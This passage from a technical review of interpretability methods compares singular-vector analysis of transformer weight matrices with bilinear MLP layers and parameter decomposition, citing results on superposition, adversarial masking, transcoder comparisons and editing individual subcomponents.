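These causal tests can show that a readable direction is irrelevant to a task, and they reduce the problem of redundancy. But the masks only select among the directions the SVD supplies, so the tests can't show that singular directions are the right units. Superposition is the main reason to doubt that they are, because overlapping features can't all be orthogonal singular directions.

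Suppose a residual stream of width two stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart, and each of three hidden neurons reads one of them:

```
neuron 1    1.00    0.00
neuron 2   -0.50    0.87
neuron 3   -0.50   -0.87
```

The SVD returns only two input directions for the three features, and because both singular values are 1.22, any two perpendicular directions are equally valid. The neurons, however, separate the features perfectly after ReLU. For example, an input along feature 1 produces pre-activations of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. The neurons, rather than the singular directions, are therefore the units to interpret in this case.

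If the first row were ten times larger, the singular values would be 10.02 and 1.22. The leading direction would be exactly feature 1, and the trailing direction would be a mixture of the other two features. Something similar may explain why GPT-2's components become harder to read as their singular values get smaller. A feature that dominates a matrix can occupy its own component, but the many weaker features are mixed together in the rest.

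*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives a more general version of this reply. The researchers trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. On its own, the model arranged them in opposing pairs. When they added an attention head that had to respond to one pair of features, the leading singular directions of the head's query–key matrix lined up with that pair, and the other 18 features moved into the remaining eight dimensions. In a larger test with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs, and all 20 lined up with singular directions.

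Franco and colleagues also prove that the alignment is exact when a head needs only one pair and the features are evenly spread, and approximate when the features overlap only slightly. So an individual matrix can have meaningful singular directions despite superposition in the residual stream, if it uses few features and training can move those features apart.

The reply is weaker for MLP layers. The main results cover heads that use fewer features than they have dimensions, whereas an MLP matrix probably has to handle far more features. The 20 pairs also had different target strengths, from 26 down to 7, which would have helped keep the singular values distinct.

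### Nearly equal singular values

When two components have the same singular value σ, their sum is σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). Rotating u₁ and u₂ within their plane, and v₁ and v₂ by the same angle within theirs, leaves this sum unchanged, so only the two planes are well defined. When the values are close but not equal, the individual directions are well defined, but a small change to the matrix can rotate them a lot. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has its singular directions along the axes, and changing both zeros to 0.01 turns them by 32 degrees.

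Most components of a trained matrix have singular values close to those of their neighbours. In the BERT model that Hsu and colleagues measured, the average gap between one singular value and the next was less than 0.003 across most of the spectrum. A small change in the weights could therefore mix neighbouring components thoroughly. The first few components usually have more widely spaced singular values, and their overlap with the directions of the activations suggests that they aren't arbitrary. It would be safer to interpret neighbouring components further down the spectrum as a group.

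Millidge and Black acknowledged that the network might do its processing along combinations of singular directions, which their method could not rule out. To test this, a researcher could rotate groups of neighbouring components and repeat the labelling and the causal tests. If the rotated directions did equally well, the individual singular directions would have no special status.

### The nonlinearity acts on neurons

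Even when a component of an up projection has a stable, readable direction, its effect depends on the other components. Neuron j receives the sum of σᵢuᵢⱼ(vᵢ · x) over all the components, where uᵢⱼ is entry j of uᵢ, and then applies the nonlinearity φ to the total. Suppose one component adds 1 to a neuron's input, another adds −1, and the rest add 0. With ReLU the output is 0, and removing the first component leaves it at 0. If the second component were already absent, removing the first would lower the output from 1 to 0, so no single number describes the first component's contribution.

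Yan and colleagues measured such interactions in GPT-2 Small, using their sparse units instead of singular components. Units in the up projection interacted broadly through the nonlinearity, while the contributions of units in the down projection were nearly uncorrelated, with a few exceptions. Gates are a further complication in Gemma-2-2B, where the directions of the raw up projection failed Manvi and Tajreen's tests of whether directions capture a layer's output. They passed in every layer once the method accounted for the average gate activations.

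Direct-contribution scores are more reliable for down projections because nothing nonlinear happens between the component and the residual stream. But a down projection's detector is a direction across thousands of neurons and has no word list of its own, so only half of the unit is readable. A commenter on Millidge and Black's post warned against concluding too much from how easily linear methods find linear structure, since much of the relevant information may be nonlinear. Other approaches address the causes of these problems. Bilinear layers remove the activation function φ, and parameter decomposition drops the requirement that components be orthogonal.

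## Can other factorisations find better components than singular vectors?

Bilinear layers have to be built into a model or introduced by fine-tuning, whereas parameter decomposition works on trained models with ordinary MLPs.

### MLP layers without an activation function

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP with the nonlinearity φ left out:

MLP(x) = W_down (W_gate x ⊙ W_up x)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse such layers from their weights alone. Each hidden number is the product of two dot products with x, so every output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of input numbers:

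output k = Σ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

The weights Bₖᵢⱼ form a third-order tensor, an array with one index for the output and two for the inputs. This tensor describes the layer exactly.

To see what drives the output along a chosen direction u, they add up the tensor's slices, weighted by the entries of u. The result is a d by d matrix Q, and the output along u is xᵀQx. Because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, averaging Q with its transpose changes nothing, so they can take Q to be symmetric. A symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, which gives

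u · MLP(x) = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each term depends on a single input direction, so dropping it has the same effect regardless of which other terms remain. That isn't true of the components of an up projection in an ordinary MLP. Keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best approximation of Q at each rank.

Suppose x₁ measures negation, x₂ measures negative sentiment, and the layer should promote positive words when both are present, as in "not bad". The output x₁x₂ does this. Its matrix Q has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). A negative word alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding "not" increases the contribution from the positive eigenvalue and shrinks the one from the negative eigenvalue.

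Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. It had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, whose eigenvectors together predicted the circuit's output with a correlation of 0.66. They say they cherry-picked the example. The example also shows that removing φ doesn't remove the problem with orthogonality, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) both mix negation and sentiment.

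### How few eigenvectors are enough?

In an image classifier with one bilinear layer, trained on handwritten digits, the natural output directions were the ten digits. Each digit had 512 eigenvectors, and keeping only a handful of them lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Many of the leading eigenvectors resembled pen strokes, such as the top bar of a 5. The first eigenvector was similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

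A language model has no such short list of output directions, so Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. In three bilinear transformers with 33 to 335 million parameters, predictions of a feature's activation from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with its actual activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

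These correlations don't show that a truncated language model would still work. They cover only tokens on which the feature was active, so they wouldn't reveal whether an approximation also responded to the wrong tokens. They also don't measure the model's predictions, and they depend on the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed.

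Storing eigenvectors would save memory only if fewer than about 12 were enough for each output direction. A bilinear layer with a hidden width of 4d has 12d² parameters, and storing one eigenvector for each of d output directions takes d². The correlations suggest that so few might be enough, but a fair test would have to measure perplexity.

Giving up φ appears to raise the loss only slightly. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models with about 30 million parameters and compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, the gated form in most current models. When trained on the same amount of text, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337 and the SwiGLU model 1.321. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less training. With equal training time, the gap almost disappeared (1.337 against 1.336), because bilinear layers are slightly faster to compute.

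They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually making its activation function linear during 400 million tokens of fine-tuning. Its final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that had the same fine-tuning but kept its activation function. That is about 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still narrowing when fine-tuning ended. It is unknown whether larger models could be converted with as little fine-tuning and as small an increase in loss.

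### Learning parts that each input rarely needs

Parameter decomposition writes a model's weights as a sum of learned parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few for any one input. The total number of parts can still be large.

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), made each part a full set of weights for the whole network. For each input, it used gradients to estimate which parts mattered, kept the top k, and trained them to reproduce the original output. The parts also had to add up to the original weights, and a penalty pushed them towards low rank. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain that this was impractical because every part took as much memory as the model, gradients often give poor estimates of the effect of removing a part, and the method worked only if the researcher guessed k almost exactly.

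Local loss landscape decomposition, also from 2025, looks for directions in weight space such that each example's gradient can be reconstructed from only a few of them. These components can have rank above one. Because the method relies on gradients, it describes the effect of small changes to the weights, which may differ from the effect of removing a component entirely.

Stochastic parameter decomposition tests removal directly. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

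W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Unlike singular vectors, these vectors need not be orthogonal, and there can be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix. A small trained network gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. One with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and fully on, and the model's output should stay the same in every case. Training penalises changes in the output, any difference between W and the sum of the subcomponents, and high values of g. Without the penalty on g, the network could declare everything important.

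The method of Bushnaq and colleagues recovers features in superposition that an SVD has to mix. They gave it 20 subcomponents for a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. Five matched the features almost perfectly, and the other 15 shrank to nearly nothing. In another toy model, 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions. The input matrix split into 100 subcomponents, one per function, although its rank could not exceed 50. The output matrix split into 50 subcomponents that were always important together, so it seems to work as a single unit.

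Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to transformers. On a toy attention-only model, it matched the model's output with fewer rank-one pieces than truncated SVD needed. They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, which said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. In the first MLP layer, two subcomponents were active only on Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other athlete's.

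Training on only two sentences could also build a new, smaller circuit instead of finding the one GPT-2 uses. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing a random subset of the matrices with subcomponents at each step, so that the subcomponents had to work alongside the original weights.

### Why random removal isn't a strict enough test

Random masks test the average case, so they can miss errors that cancel on average. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change a token's score, half of them by +0.1 and half by −0.1. With all of them on, the changes cancel. Random masks leave a typical error of only 0.3, but switching off just the negative ones raises the score by 5, which is enough to change most predictions.

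Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging masks the importances allow. When they trained without it, the adversary could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, has five loss terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises |
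|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's predictions under the adversary's masks |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the predictions under random masks |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance, summed over subcomponents and tokens |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Weight difference | The gap between each original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents |

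The method keeps whatever the other components leave out of each weight matrix as an extra component with an importance of zero. The adversary can switch this component on or off too, so none of the model's computation can be hidden in it.

Frequency minimality is needed because two unrelated mechanisms can share one rank-one matrix. If both write to the same direction u, then uvᵀ + uwᵀ equals u(v + w)ᵀ, and importance minimality alone does not favour separating them. The frequency term adds a penalty of roughly s log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent that is important on s tokens. The penalty is about 4,480 for one subcomponent that is important on 500 tokens, but about 3,990 in total for two that are important on 250 tokens each, so splitting them reduces it.

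Requiring the output to stay the same under any combination of removals also rules out a lookup table. Without that requirement, training could create a separate part for every input and mark only that part as important, which would reproduce the training data perfectly but reveal nothing about the model. With the requirement, this fails because the parts created for other inputs may also be active and change the output.

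The test can also be too strict. When mechanisms are in superposition, the ones not in use still add a little noise, and an adversary that tunes its masks to one input can make all of that noise add up in the same direction. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same masks on a whole batch of texts. They say they don't know how much robustness a good decomposition should have.

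### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and an ordinary two-matrix MLP, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end. At each token position, an average of 205 of these (2.1%), or fewer than nine per matrix, had an importance above zero.

Being able to use more subcomponents than a matrix's rank mattered less than one might expect. The 24 matrices each have a rank of at most 768, so their ranks add up to at most 18,432, nearly twice the number of subcomponents in use. Some individual matrices may still have more subcomponents than their rank. Runs with half to four times as many subcomponents available all ended with a similar number in use, so availability didn't limit how many were used.

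Reconstruction was good with all subcomponents switched on and noticeably worse with only the important ones. The last column of the table gives the share of its original training after which the model had the same loss as the reconstruction.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Training compute matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
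| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Running the model on about 205 subcomponents per token therefore raises perplexity by 26%, from 15.0 to 18.9. The loss understates this difference, because even a weak language model predicts common words well. Measured in training compute, the restricted model lacks most of what the original gained late in training.

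The decomposition also fails when masks are chosen adversarially, which shows that some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents do matter. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Guessing evenly over the vocabulary would give at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model was assigning very little probability to tokens that the original model predicted.

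A bracket-closing example shows how much a weaker test can miss. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched off everything outside a chosen set, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the bracket. That set failed completely once the adversary could switch other subcomponents back on, while a set of 158 held up better. The same doubt applies to the sparse masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained over singular directions, because those masks also set the unselected directions in one fixed way.

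Individual subcomponents nevertheless had clear effects. Two in the down projections of the last two layers seemed to specialise in closing angle brackets. Removing both cut the probability of ">" to 0.046 and shifted the model's predictions to other closing symbols.

### Are subcomponents better than transcoders?

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, wider networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using only a few active units at a time. They replaced all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active parts, the subcomponents raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under three ways of counting those parts. But the test measures the model's final predictions, which the subcomponents were trained on, while transcoders normally learn to copy each layer's output.

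When transcoders were trained on the final predictions too, the best ones did better than the subcomponents. One set raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the subcomponents. These transcoders had learned to work under one particular condition, though. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 3 when they received activations already altered by earlier transcoders. The subcomponents stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. (It is odd that these figures exceed the rise of 0.23 from masking all 24 matrices, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

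A language model tested how coherent each subcomponent or ordinary transcoder unit was by trying to pick, from five texts, the one that didn't activate it. Subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder units, provided importances below 0.1 were ignored. The case for subcomponents therefore depends more on their being pieces of the model's own weights, which a researcher can edit directly, than on their readability.

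### Editing one subcomponent

One subcomponent of the layer 2 down projection responds to the first character of text emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly responds to colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues kept its input direction v and replaced its output direction with the unembedding direction for the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

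Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA adapters trained for the same purpose. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both kinds of text less than the hand edit. The hand edit needed no training examples, although finding the subcomponent had already required a full decomposition. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them.

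A later experiment in 2026 used the same decomposition to suppress German by fine-tuning a single number, the multiplier on one subcomponent. The subcomponent belongs to an attention value matrix in the last layer, so the result is evidence about the method, not about MLPs. Training turned the multiplier negative. Loss on German rose to the level of guessing evenly among all tokens, while loss on English rose by less than 0.1. Training on about four German tokens was enough, compared with 32 for LoRA adapters.

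The training objective protected only English, and the adapters often damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. Changing the single multiplier left French and Spanish almost unaffected but still harmed Italian. The subcomponent's automatic label covered only German, but a closer look at the texts that activated it suggested that the label was incomplete.

An earlier attempt had trained multipliers on 16 subcomponents and damaged the model's performance in several languages. Most of the 16 had labels about foreign text in general, so the researcher switched to the one labelled German. Reading the labels helped to fix a mistake in the objective. However, the low count of German tokens understates how much German text the method used, because the decomposition had already processed far more.

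### Why one global ranking can't do this

Truncation uses the same ranking of components for every input. A single ranking can't reflect that a subcomponent for emoticons or German is unnecessary on most inputs but essential on a few.

Suppose dropping part A causes a squared output error of 100 on one token in 100,000 and no error elsewhere, for an average of 0.001. Dropping part B causes an error of 0.01 on every token, so its average is ten times higher. An activation-aware ranking would discard A first, even though losing A would ruin the output on those rare tokens and losing B might never change a prediction. Fisher weighting has the same problem because it also averages over the data.

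Causal importance separates how often a subcomponent is needed from how much it matters when it is. This doesn't make the model smaller, because any of the 9,972 subcomponents may be essential on the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory. Storing them would take between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the larger MLP matrices, compared with 28 million for the original matrices. Skipping the unimportant subcomponents could in principle save arithmetic, but it would require a way to identify them on each token.

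### Cost, tuning and repeatability

In this decomposition, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, calculated from its published dimensions. That is eight times as many as the model being decomposed. It was trained on 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training this network took about twice as much compute as training the original model, not counting the repeated runs with random and adversarial masks. At that ratio, decomposing even a 7-billion-parameter model would require a major training run.

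Stochastic decomposition is less sensitive to its settings than the attribution-based method, but the adversarial version still needs tuning. If the weight on importance minimality is too high, reconstruction collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. The learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary also need careful adjustment for each new model, but the number of subcomponents matters much less.

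Repeated runs find largely different subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the model with five random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity between the matched rank-one matrices was 0.28, well above the 0.01 for untrained ones but far below a perfect match of 1. The average for their output directions alone was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. An SVD gives the same components every time, as long as the singular values differ. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, even a clearly labelled subcomponent belongs to just one workable way of dividing up the weights, and another run could divide them differently.
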